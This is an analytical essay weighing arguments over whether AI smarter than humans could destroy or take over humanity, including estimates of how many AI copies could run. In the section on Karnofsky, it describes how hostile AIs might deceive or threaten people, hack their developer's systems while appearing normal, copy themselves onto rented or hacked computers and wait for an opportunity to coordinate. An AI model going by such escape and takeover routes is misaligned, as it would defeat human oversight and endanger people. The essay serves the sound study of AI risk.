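# Whether AI smarter than any human could destroy humanity

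## What is claimed, and what "smarter than any human" leaves open

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. Philosophers and computer scientists discussed it long before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and governments and newspapers have since taken it up too. Much of the discussion starts from the expectation that developers will eventually build AI smarter than any human, and many arguments go directly from there to the conclusion that such AI could destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a single step from "advanced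 intelligence" to "human extinction" is too coarse, because every link between the two needs its own evidence.

### How much smarter, and destroyed in what sense

Human-level AI can do roughly what a capable person can do across most intellectual tasks. It could work as a competent accountant one month and a competent translator the next. Superhuman AI is somewhat better than the best human at most of these tasks. It would draft better contracts than the best lawyer alive and find better proofs than the best mathematician, but an aircraft maker's whole engineering staff might still design better aircraft. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It would be so much better at law than the best lawyer alive that the gap between that lawyer and a first-year law student would be small by comparison.

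"Smarter than any human" could describe a system slightly smarter than the best human or one that outthinks all eight billion people together. Published definitions vary across this range. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "artificial superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for "artificial general intelligence" at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and describes superintelligence as perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, notes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast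 of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

It is also doubtful whether "smarter" refers to a single quantity. Learning, reasoning, language use and creativity are different capacities, and a machine can improve in one while lagging in another. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this worry along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply that a being that had the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a perfectly clear sense. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales allows that the advantage could come from several systems, each better than people in a different domain, pooling their abilities, provided they can cooperate.

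"Destroy humanity" can also mean more than one thing, including extinction and takeover. Extinction is the death of every human. A plague that killed ninety-nine people in a hundred would not be extinction, because it would leave some eighty million survivors. Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world that humans cannot reverse, whether or not they kill anyone. If AI systems ran every army, court and power station, and no vote or revolt could win these back, that would be a takeover even if people lived long and comfortable lives.

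Authors define doom differently. Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity has failed to survive if it dies out, if its numbers stay drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI holds political control but allows people a good deal of autonomy in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would count such a world if humanity had permanently lost its influence over the course of civilisation. Bales describes a borderline case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a galaxy-wide civilisation where humans have no say. Someone who puts the chance of "doom" at ten per cent may have any of these outcomes in mind.

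### The step about power

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a post for the research project AI Impacts, sets out a fuller version of the usual argument in three steps. Grace reconstructed the argument from many conversations with people who worry about AI, to look for its gaps.

1. **Goal-directed systems.** Superhuman AI, if anyone builds it, is likely to choose its actions because they bring about some outcome. Businesses have reason to want this, since a system with a goal can work out the strategy by itself. Training may also produce it when nobody intended it, and a system with partly inconsistent aims may come under pressure to make them consistent.
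2. **Bad goals.** The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals precisely, or how to give a system a chosen goal reliably, and most goals give some reason to gather resources and control. Grace's example is a system with the sole objective of maximising a company's revenue. It may serve the company well until it has the influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society.
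3. **Enough power.** If such systems exist on "a scale likely to occur", they could together wrest the future out of human hands.

Steps 1 and 2 concern what AI would try to do, and step 3 concerns whether it could do it. An AI could have appalling goals but lack the means to achieve them, as many people who wanted to rule the world have. It might also be able to defeat every army on Earth but have no inclination to do so. Even strong arguments about how hard it is to give AI good goals therefore do not help establish step 3.

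Some versions of the argument tuck the step about power into a definition. When Cappelen and colleagues speak of "extremely powerful" AI, they mean systems with the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. Their first premise thus already covers most of what Grace puts in step 3, and a reader who takes "extremely powerful" to mean "smarter than any human" will grant it without noticing. (They do argue separately that AI of roughly human-level intelligence could pose such a threat.)

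Grace also considers the total amount of cognitive labour, meaning the useful thinking done by all the minds or copies combined. Grace remarks that AI systems that were together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. "Superhuman" describes the quality of a mind and does not specify where total capability falls between those extremes.

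### Sudden and gradual forms

Step 3 could be true because superhuman AI would destroy humanity rapidly, or because it would slowly come to control the future. Grace's argument requires only one of these to be true.

AI might destroy humanity rapidly if it became far more intelligent than people, perhaps through an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI builds a better one. It could then devise technology or schemes that no human could foresee or counter. This scenario assumes a lot about AI, because progress would have to continue far past the human level and the tasks that decide conflicts would have to offer ample headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

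Alternatively, highly destructive ideas might be within reach of minds only slightly smarter than ours. AI would not need to be far more capable than people, but the ideas would have to exist, be just beyond what the smartest people have thought of, and be usable by someone with ordinary resources. Human researchers with good tools might then find them too, so the danger would not be unique to AI. This danger could also arrive sooner, since AI may take a long time to become exceptionally intelligent but could find such an idea almost as soon as it surpassed the best human. Grace considers rapid destruction unlikely on its face, since it has never happened before, and asks its proponents for evidence that the feedback from AI to better AI would be fast.

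AI systems could also gain power gradually, without a secret weapon. They would earn, bargain and persuade somewhat more successfully than people, year after year, until they held more power than people did. Kasirzadeh's later paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are single overwhelming events, with smaller harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that existing trends and incentives could cost people their influence over key societal systems, without any single transformative advance in AI. This goes further than Grace's gradual scenario because it doesn't require any AI system to have hostile aims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts and argues that the gradual scenarios rest on a shared assumption of uninterrupted technological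 progress.

The gradual form has a gap that is easy to miss because "power" can mean two things. Bales distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. Illegitimate power over someone always leaves that person worse placed, but one person can gain the power to do things without others losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and influential while the patients gain years of life. The standard reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and this reason concerns the power to do things. Concluding that humans will lose out requires a further claim, such as that AI would take resources people need or control people to stop them interfering. Bales thinks such claims can be supported in several ways, but that the radical forms of human disempowerment depend on extremely strong assumptions about AI, and that the existing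 arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

### The claim at its strongest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the boldest case that AI would win. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, devotes a chapter, "We'd Lose", to a contest between humanity and superintelligence. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* expand on how hard it would be to counter, contain or keep up with such a system.

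*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the book's online supplement, starts from hardware. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest biological neurons fire about a hundred times. If the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, then a billion operations a second would do the work of a million spikes, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take about fifty-three minutes. Such minds would also need no sleep, and could copy themselves and trade experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares add that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, since small advantages compound. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The calculation is, as they say, a bound on what physics permits, not a forecast of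 a particular machine. It also covers only the speed of thinking, not the speed of physical processes such as shipping steel.

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer for the magazine The Argument doubts much of the book but agrees that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Whether developers could shape its wants so that it would not remains uncertain. The reviewer compares people trying to trap a superintelligence to young children trying to fool adults. Children lie to one parent about what the other has said, unaware that parents text each other. A five-year-old with superglue all over both hands is astounded that anyone can infer what happened to the superglue. Those with less experience cannot tell which clues will give them away, and trying harder does not help. People also might not carry out even a good plan for trapping a superintelligence,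 since users around the world already paste AI output into their own computers and run it unsupervised.

Rendall and colleagues, who write for scholars of international relations, reach the same conclusion. They compare the claim that people could keep control of a superintelligence determined to thwart them to imagining that small children could control an adult, or that gorillas could control humans. The superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it switched on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. In their view, people could stop it only before it reached superintelligence. They also report two doubts from the political scientist James Fearon. He thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and he asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can currently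 conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

These analogies work because they assume an enormous gap in intelligence. If a mind stands to people as people stand to gorillas, it would be surprising if people won. The analogies don't settle what would happen with a system only slightly better than the best human. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, makes an argument that doesn't need the gap. Even if AIs only had abilities similar to those of humans, they could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and they could have the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. This argument is more useful for anyone interested in superhuman AI, but it depends less on intelligence and more on numbers, resources and coordination, each of which needs its own support.

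Experts disagree about AI's abilities as well as its motives. Amadori and colleagues sort published opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of "dominance" believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will easily be able to neutralise every opponent's defences. Adherents of "extinction" believe that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or fall permanently under its power. Both groups think superintelligence would be strong enough to overpower everyone else, but they disagree over whether its makers could control it. Adherents of "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone such radical new capabilities. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals depart from those its designers intended, and a review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats it as an open question whether such AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

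### Three dates and a changing world

Forecasts of when "powerful AI" will arrive can refer to three kinds of AI, with different arrival dates. One is human-level AI. Another is takeover-capable AI, which would succeed in a takeover if it tried, given the defences, machines and rival systems of its time. The last is AI that could kill every human and survive afterwards.

AI runs on chips and power plants that people maintain, so it may be able to take over the world before it can survive without people. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, with enough machines and industry to maintain and copy themselves, or they would bring themselves down too. They could plausibly take control earlier and keep people working on the physical tasks. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra calls self-sufficiency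 "a pretty late milestone". Depending on people gives AI a reason to wait but doesn't prevent it from killing them. A system that was indifferent to its own survival, or mistaken about it, might act sooner.

AI could also be dangerous before it reaches human level. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that more limited systems can already be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions. A system that was outstanding at breaking into computers might be dangerous even if it was useless at half of all office work.

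Whether an AI system is "takeover-capable" depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. In a country where people drive the lorries, fly the aircraft and guard the power stations, an AI model can do little without human help. The same model would have a much better chance of taking over if it were in charge of an automated army and automated factories. Planned Obsolescence forecasts a world in which every country relies wholly on an automated military and AI systems would find it "trivial" to take over "if they wanted to".

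Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation into a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the gap G is shorthand and can't be used to calculate risk. The gap may widen and still leave a safe margin, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe. The formula does show that the gap can change even if the AI does not, because defences can decay or improve.

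Whether an AI system could take over also depends on what other AI systems exist. Bales points out that people attacked by an AI system would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and that if there were several strong systems, people might ally with some against others. A system that could have conquered the world of 2020 might fail in a later world whose defenders have AI nearly as good, so the date when AI becomes capable of takeover can move later as well as earlier.

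### How one figure can hide opposite views

The difference between "could" and "would" has a simple expression in probabilities:

P(takeover) = P(able) × P(tries, given able)

The product needs no separate factor for success, since takeover-capable AI is by definition AI that would succeed if it tried. Consider two forecasters.

| | Able | Tries, given able | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
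| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both put the chance of an AI takeover at 9 per cent. A thinks AI is 90 per cent likely to become capable of a takeover, but only 10 per cent likely to have bad goals if it does. B thinks AI is 10 per cent likely to become capable, and 90 per cent likely to have bad goals if it does. If new evidence convinced both of them only that takeover-capable AI is certain to arrive, A's estimate would rise to 10 per cent and B's to 90. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10 to 25 per cent. A published figure like this does not show whether the forecaster's reasoning is closer to A's or B's. The chance of extinction also depends on how likely a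 takeover is to kill everyone. If that likelihood is one in three, a 9 per cent chance of takeover means a 3 per cent chance of extinction by takeover.

The two factors can influence each other. Grace notes that for almost any human goal, seizing the universe would be an absurdly inefficient way to pursue it, and that how far this changes for AI depends on how much easier seizing it would be. A system that could win easily has more reason to try than one that could barely win, so an estimate of whether a system would try has to specify how large its advantage is.

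Cappelen and colleagues divide the probability differently. They name four ways humanity could survive: science hits a barrier, governments ban the research, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable systems with harmful goals. Destruction requires all four to fail. The last belongs under "able", even though it looks like a matter of safety practice, because a system that its overseers can always catch and switch off is not takeover-capable, however clever it is. The two-factor product leaves out gradual disempowerment without a takeover attempt, so a forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to add its probability separately.

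## One superhuman mind against a whole society

Grace's first objection to the step about power is that a superhuman AI would still be one mind, and one mind achieves very little by itself. Aircraft, vaccines and armies come from large groups of people building on what earlier groups worked out. If human power comes from this shared work, an AI could out-think every individual and still be far weaker than humanity. Her critics can accept most of this and still answer that AI could also have that accumulated knowledge and work in large numbers.

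### What one mind can do

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. He relies on inventions inherited from Alice and everyone who lived between them, including the ships, banks and phone networks that bring him these things. He also lives among far more people, who have far better ways to cooperate. The high point of cooperation in Alice's life might be an occasional gathering of several tribes. Intelligence makes less difference within Bob's society, since geniuses today live much as people of average intelligence do.

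The standard reference for this view is Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, which Grace cites but had not read. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, describes three ways living things adapt. Evolution changes genes over many generations. An animal can learn by trial and error, but most of what it learns dies with it. People also imitate one another, so each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered. Arctic explorers starved where the Inuit lived well because the explorers did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothes, and being clever did not help them work it out in time. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and no genius among them replaced these with anything like the Hindu-Arabic system that children now learn at primary school.

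The essay overstates the idea in places. It calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none", and suggests that a cat's brain could be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. It gives no experimental evidence for either claim. But the objection to AI takeover depends only on the weaker claim that a person's power comes much more from their society than from their brain.

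For AI, this means that a system twice as smart as any human would not have technology twice as good. Grace expects that, if it were paid, it would sell its work and buy a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy. Her main example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann's help. She allows that the project might have taken twice as many person-years without certain individuals, but suspects that these were mostly people in leadership roles. She estimates that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

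That factor is too high if it is meant to measure thinking. Most of the hundred thousand people built and ran the plants that separated uranium and made plutonium, while a much smaller group did the physics. An AI that replaced all the physicists would have matched most of the project's thinking but would still have had no plants. The example supports Grace's conclusion about power better than her arithmetic about intelligence.

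In a note, she adds that some achievements depend on the best individual rather than on the group's combined ability. Suppose that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten. Humanity together can't solve a ten either, so the first AI to do so has outdone all of society at that task, although it is only a little better than the best mathematician. Coming up with a destructive idea just beyond human reach would be an achievement of this kind, but building and using the weapon usually would not.

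Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a more general conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people worried about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI would be the more intelligent of the two. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes pictures, which would have been much faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022.

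Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess is an exception, because a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They expect few important tasks to resemble chess, because rapid calculation seldom decides the outcome. In tasks that do resemble it, a "human with AI" would in practice just approve what the AI proposes. Comparing AI alone with humans who use AI also assumes that people's AI tools stay on their side, which is disputed.

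### Clever people and power

If intelligence were a strong source of power, clever people should be very powerful, but Grace finds few signs that they are. People with an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches, apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are on average only slightly smarter than the public. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Writers, actors and comedians sometimes become very successful by displaying their cleverness, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, less often become rich and famous. (Grace allows that this difference may only reflect which fields happen to reward a few stars.) Other species also show a weak link between intelligence and power, since elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them.

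Pay is a poor measure of power. Even with an average gap of only a few thousand dollars, nearly everyone at the top of governments and large firms could still be unusually clever. Politicians are a better test because they do hold power, and they show that voters and parties also reward other things, such as trustworthiness, allies and money. Grace's point is that an AI might have great intelligence but be short of everything else.

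The comparison between elephants and gnats is weaker evidence, because neither species is trying to rule the other and neither accumulates knowledge over generations, which Grace herself thinks made humans powerful. Humans have both intelligence and culture, and their record is mixed. They largely decide how many elephants there are and where they live, but they have not managed to get rid of gnats, which are small, numerous and quick to breed.

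Differences in intelligence among people may be too small to reveal much about AI. Someone who studied only cars with between 100 and 105 horsepower would find that engine power had almost no effect on speed. Similarly, if all humans fall within a narrow range of intelligence, intelligence could matter enormously without a survey of humans revealing it.

Grace doubts that the band is narrow, and uses chess to show it. Chess players have Elo ratings, which convert the gap between two players into an expected score. A player who trails by d points can expect to score

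E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, which gives the weaker one an expected score of about one point in a hundred thousand games. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses on a question-and-answer site that Grace treats with due caution. The human range is therefore large compared with the space below it. Machines also took a long time to cross it, from amateur level in the 1950s to world-champion level in 1997.

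These figures show that people can perform very differently, but a chess rating reflects thousands of hours of practice as well as general ability. Two equally intelligent people can be 2,000 points apart because one of them studied the game. We also can't infer from the gap between the worst and best players how far a machine could surpass the best.

The IQ comparisons are therefore most useful for AI just above the human range. If thirty points of IQ bring a modest pay rise, then a system thirty points above the smartest person, with one person's working hours and contacts, would probably be successful but not dominant. *Limits to Learning* similarly claims that even someone with an exceptional IQ can't gain so much power that a modest number of other people couldn't stop them, and that a president without supporters has little more power than anyone else. None of this is good evidence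 about superintelligence, which would lie far outside the measured range. The evidence also comes from people, who can't use higher earnings to run thousands of copies of themselves, as an AI might.

### Companies and governments

Organisations are a closer comparison to superhuman AI than individuals are, because they already do things that no single human could. Grace restates the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, such as revenue, that are not the same as human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals they want. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future from humans. They do cause real problems, but most people do not consider them a threat to humanity's existence, so the argument seems to prove too much.

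Grace suggests three reasons why corporations might be safer than AI. They consist of humans, who can restrain them to some degree, and they may not be smart enough or pursue their goals coherently enough to be as dangerous. She says the argument about AI has to include such differences and show that AI differs in those ways.

The most convincing difference between a company and a superhuman AI is that a company depends on its employees. A company that set out to harm everyone would need thousands of them to go along with it, and they could refuse, resign or call a newspaper. They would also be among the victims. AI systems that did the company's work would remove this check. Size is another difference. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, or about one in 2,400 of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. To grow, it has to recruit people whom its rivals also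 want, and then train each of them. An AI company can train one system and start another copy whenever it has a free computer.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* criticises the parallel on different grounds. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the most powerful AI systems pose the largest risks, they should be compared with the most powerful organisations. That comparison makes the history of organisations less reassuring. States have conquered their neighbours many times, and several could now kill a large part of humanity with nuclear weapons. But no state has conquered the world, partly because other states resisted. Whether a population of AI systems would meet similar resistance depends on how united it was.

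### A population that has read the library

Even if Henrich and Grace are right that humans became powerful through shared knowledge and cooperation, AI may be able to acquire both. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, and *Limits to Learning* itself likens this training to human imitation. A new model therefore starts in Bob's position, not Alice's. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge, and better at coordinating. In that case, AI may be in a stronger position if power comes from culture than if it comes from individual brains. She adds that a person's power also depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and grant them rights, and people may decide not to do these things for AI.

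The other half of the reply is that there could be a great many AI systems, and Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes makes the best-known case for why this matters. He sets aside motive by stipulating that, "for some weird reason", humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. The systems have roughly human abilities in research and planning. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason.

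Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop hostile AIs by switching off their servers, because the AIs could find a safe place for themselves before anyone saw the need. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property and computers for them. They could also break into their own company's systems and make it look as though they were working normally. From a safe base, they could earn money, buy more hardware and develop weapons, and governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack small countries today. Even if people were cautious and ran only a few AIs, one that escaped could copy itself onto whatever computers it could rent or hack. Karnofsky calls these illustrations speculative. Switching off the servers is therefore not a complete answer, but each scenario requires many steps to go unnoticed.

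In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky goes further, arguing that the number of AIs alone would justify extreme concern, even for someone who doubts that "superintelligence" means much.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate of how many there would be rests on a difference in cost. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it for a short time. Once the training is over, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run copies. The number of copies that the same amount of computation could keep going for a year is

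copies = C / (r × s)

C is the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding two numbers. r is the number of FLOP per second needed to run one copy, and s is the number of seconds in a year, about 31.5 million.

Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation AI will need. He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036.

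1. Training takes 10^30 FLOP. This is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what developers will have available in 2036.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of her central estimate.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. Dividing that by 31.5 million gives about 320 million years, or 320 million copies running for a year each.

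This is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run themselves more cheaply, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

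The result is so large because a model processes an enormous amount of text in training. Models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as processing one afterwards. The computation used to train a model on 170 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 500 trillion tokens after training, far more than any person will ever think or say.

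### The same sum with recent figures

AI companies rarely publish these quantities for their leading models, so updating the calculation requires outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in training and have about 1.3 trillion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so each token takes about 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run the model for about 500 trillion tokens.

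To convert tokens into workers, we need to know how many tokens a worker uses. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares several estimates of the future AI population, gives two figures. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used ten tokens a second as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a hundred tokens a minute. A comment under Nesov's post instead cites an Anthropic experiment in which AI systems did research for about $22 an hour, enough to buy at most about a million tokens at the prices of the time.

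| Tokens that one copy needs | Copies for one year |
|---|---|
| 100 a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 9.5 million |
| 10 a second (Davidson) | 1.6 million |
| 1 million an hour (research experiment) | 57,000 |

The middle figure is two hundred times smaller than Karnofsky's because it is based on 770 times less training computation, which is only partly offset by each copy needing about a quarter as much computation to run. The bottom figure is lower still because recent models do their best work by producing long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Counting AGIs* explains that this kind of progress may bring human-level AI sooner but reduce the number of copies, since each has to think at length to reach that level.

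All three figures are rough. They assume that chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training one, but generating text usually leaves much of a chip's capacity idle while it waits for data from memory. They also spread the training computation over a year. If the training took a hundred days, the same computers could do that much computation again in a hundred days, so they could run 5.8 million copies at once at Davidson's rate. The copies don't need sleep, so each could work about three times as many hours as a person who works eight hours a day.

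Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) provides a check on these numbers, starting from the chips OpenAI actually had. OpenAI could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a human an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000. The estimate of 7 million covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

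On these estimates, a leading developer can run about as many AIs as a very large company has employees, which is far fewer than there are humans. At Davidson's rate, the 2026 figure is a little below the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. Grace's comparison with corporations therefore fits present hardware better than it fits the AI population Karnofsky imagines.

The population may grow quickly, but the rate depends on which model people run. Larger models take more computation to run as well as to train. Under the usual rule for dividing computation between size and data, a model's active parameters grow with the square root of its training computation, so a hundredfold increase in training gives only ten times as many copies. Nesov expects the largest models of 2028 to take fifteen times as much training computation as those of 2026 and to have six times as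 many active parameters. The number of copies would then grow about 2.5-fold, to 4 million at Davidson's rate. It would grow much faster if the model stayed the same size. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year. If that continued, 1.6 million copies would become 320 million in a little over four years.

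The world has much more computing power than one company. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, at a total of between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to keep in its context. At ten tokens a second per worker, that is equivalent to between 50 million and 2 billion people. At a million tokens an hour per worker, it is equivalent to between about 2 million and 70 million. AI agents working in long sessions would fall near the bottom of each range, and the largest models would produce fewer tokens than Kimi on the same chips. Even so, the world may be only a few years from having enough computing power for a population of the size Karnofsky describes, if all of that power were used towards one end.

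Comparing total populations can also understate what AI could do. Most of the world's five billion potential workers grow food, drive, build, teach or look after children, and very few work on any one technical problem. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. Even 57,000 AI copies that could do their work would outnumber them, and the researchers among them by far more. A population of copies much smaller than humanity could therefore do most of the world's thinking in one field, including a field that matters in a conflict.

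### Whose work the thinking does

A count of copies gives the amount of cognitive labour that AI could supply. It leaves open what the labour is for, and Grace thinks that the outcome depends on this. Only some of it will come from systems that pursue goals at all. Only part of that will serve goals of the AI's own, and only part of that will go towards taking over. The amount that matters is a product:

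hostile labour = total AI labour × share with goals × share serving the AI's own goals × share spent on takeover

Suppose a developer runs 1.6 million copies, half of them pursue goals, one in fifty of those has aims its users would reject, and these spend a quarter of their time on a plot. The plot then has the labour of 4,000 workers. These shares are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows how a plot could have only as much labour as a medium-sized firm even when more than a million copies are running.

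Most AI labour now goes to work that people have asked for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and running its products, which around a billion people use. An AI copy answering a customer's tax question has little room to plan anything else. Grace observes, however, that an AI writing advertisements could slip in material that slightly furthered its own aims while still meeting the brief.

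Karnofsky stipulates that the AIs are hostile and coordinated from the start, which sets all these shares to one. He argues that low shares in ordinary times may not be reassuring, because in a revolution, people who have behaved themselves for years can start fighting within days once they see that others will join them. AIs waiting for a good opportunity would likewise do their normal work until it came, and the hostile share could then jump from almost nothing to a large fraction. If so, measuring the share beforehand would not tell us how large it would become. But if hostile goals are rare among the AIs, there is no such jump, because few of them are willing to join. The disagreement is therefore as much about the AIs' motives as their numbers, and it matters more when there are more AIs, though a larger population doesn't settle it.

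Grace adds that if AI remains a small part of the world's thinking for a decade or two, people will gain experience with misbehaving systems while there are still too few of them to do much damage. People would not have that time if the number of AI systems reached hundreds of millions within a year or two of the first human-level system.

### Whether the copies would act together

People find it hard to organise in secret because any recruit may inform on the others. Copies of one AI model have an advantage because they are built alike, so each can guess fairly well what another would do, and they may not need to exchange many messages. Karnofsky does not discuss in detail how AIs would coordinate, but says there seem to be many ways, such as opening email accounts and writing to one another.

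Two identical copies of an AI can still be opponents. If each wants the airline it works for to make money, copies working for rival airlines will have conflicting goals. Copies would combine against humans more readily if they wanted the same state of the world, whoever brought it about. They would also have to avoid detection by the people watching them. An AI that sounded out another about a plot could not easily tell a willing partner from a test set up by its overseers.

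The AI population is also divided among companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Copies of a single model would therefore begin a takeover with a small fraction of the world's total. Companies also train their models differently, so models from two companies have less in common than two copies of one model. For all AI systems to take over together, they would have to cooperate despite having different makers and perhaps different aims.

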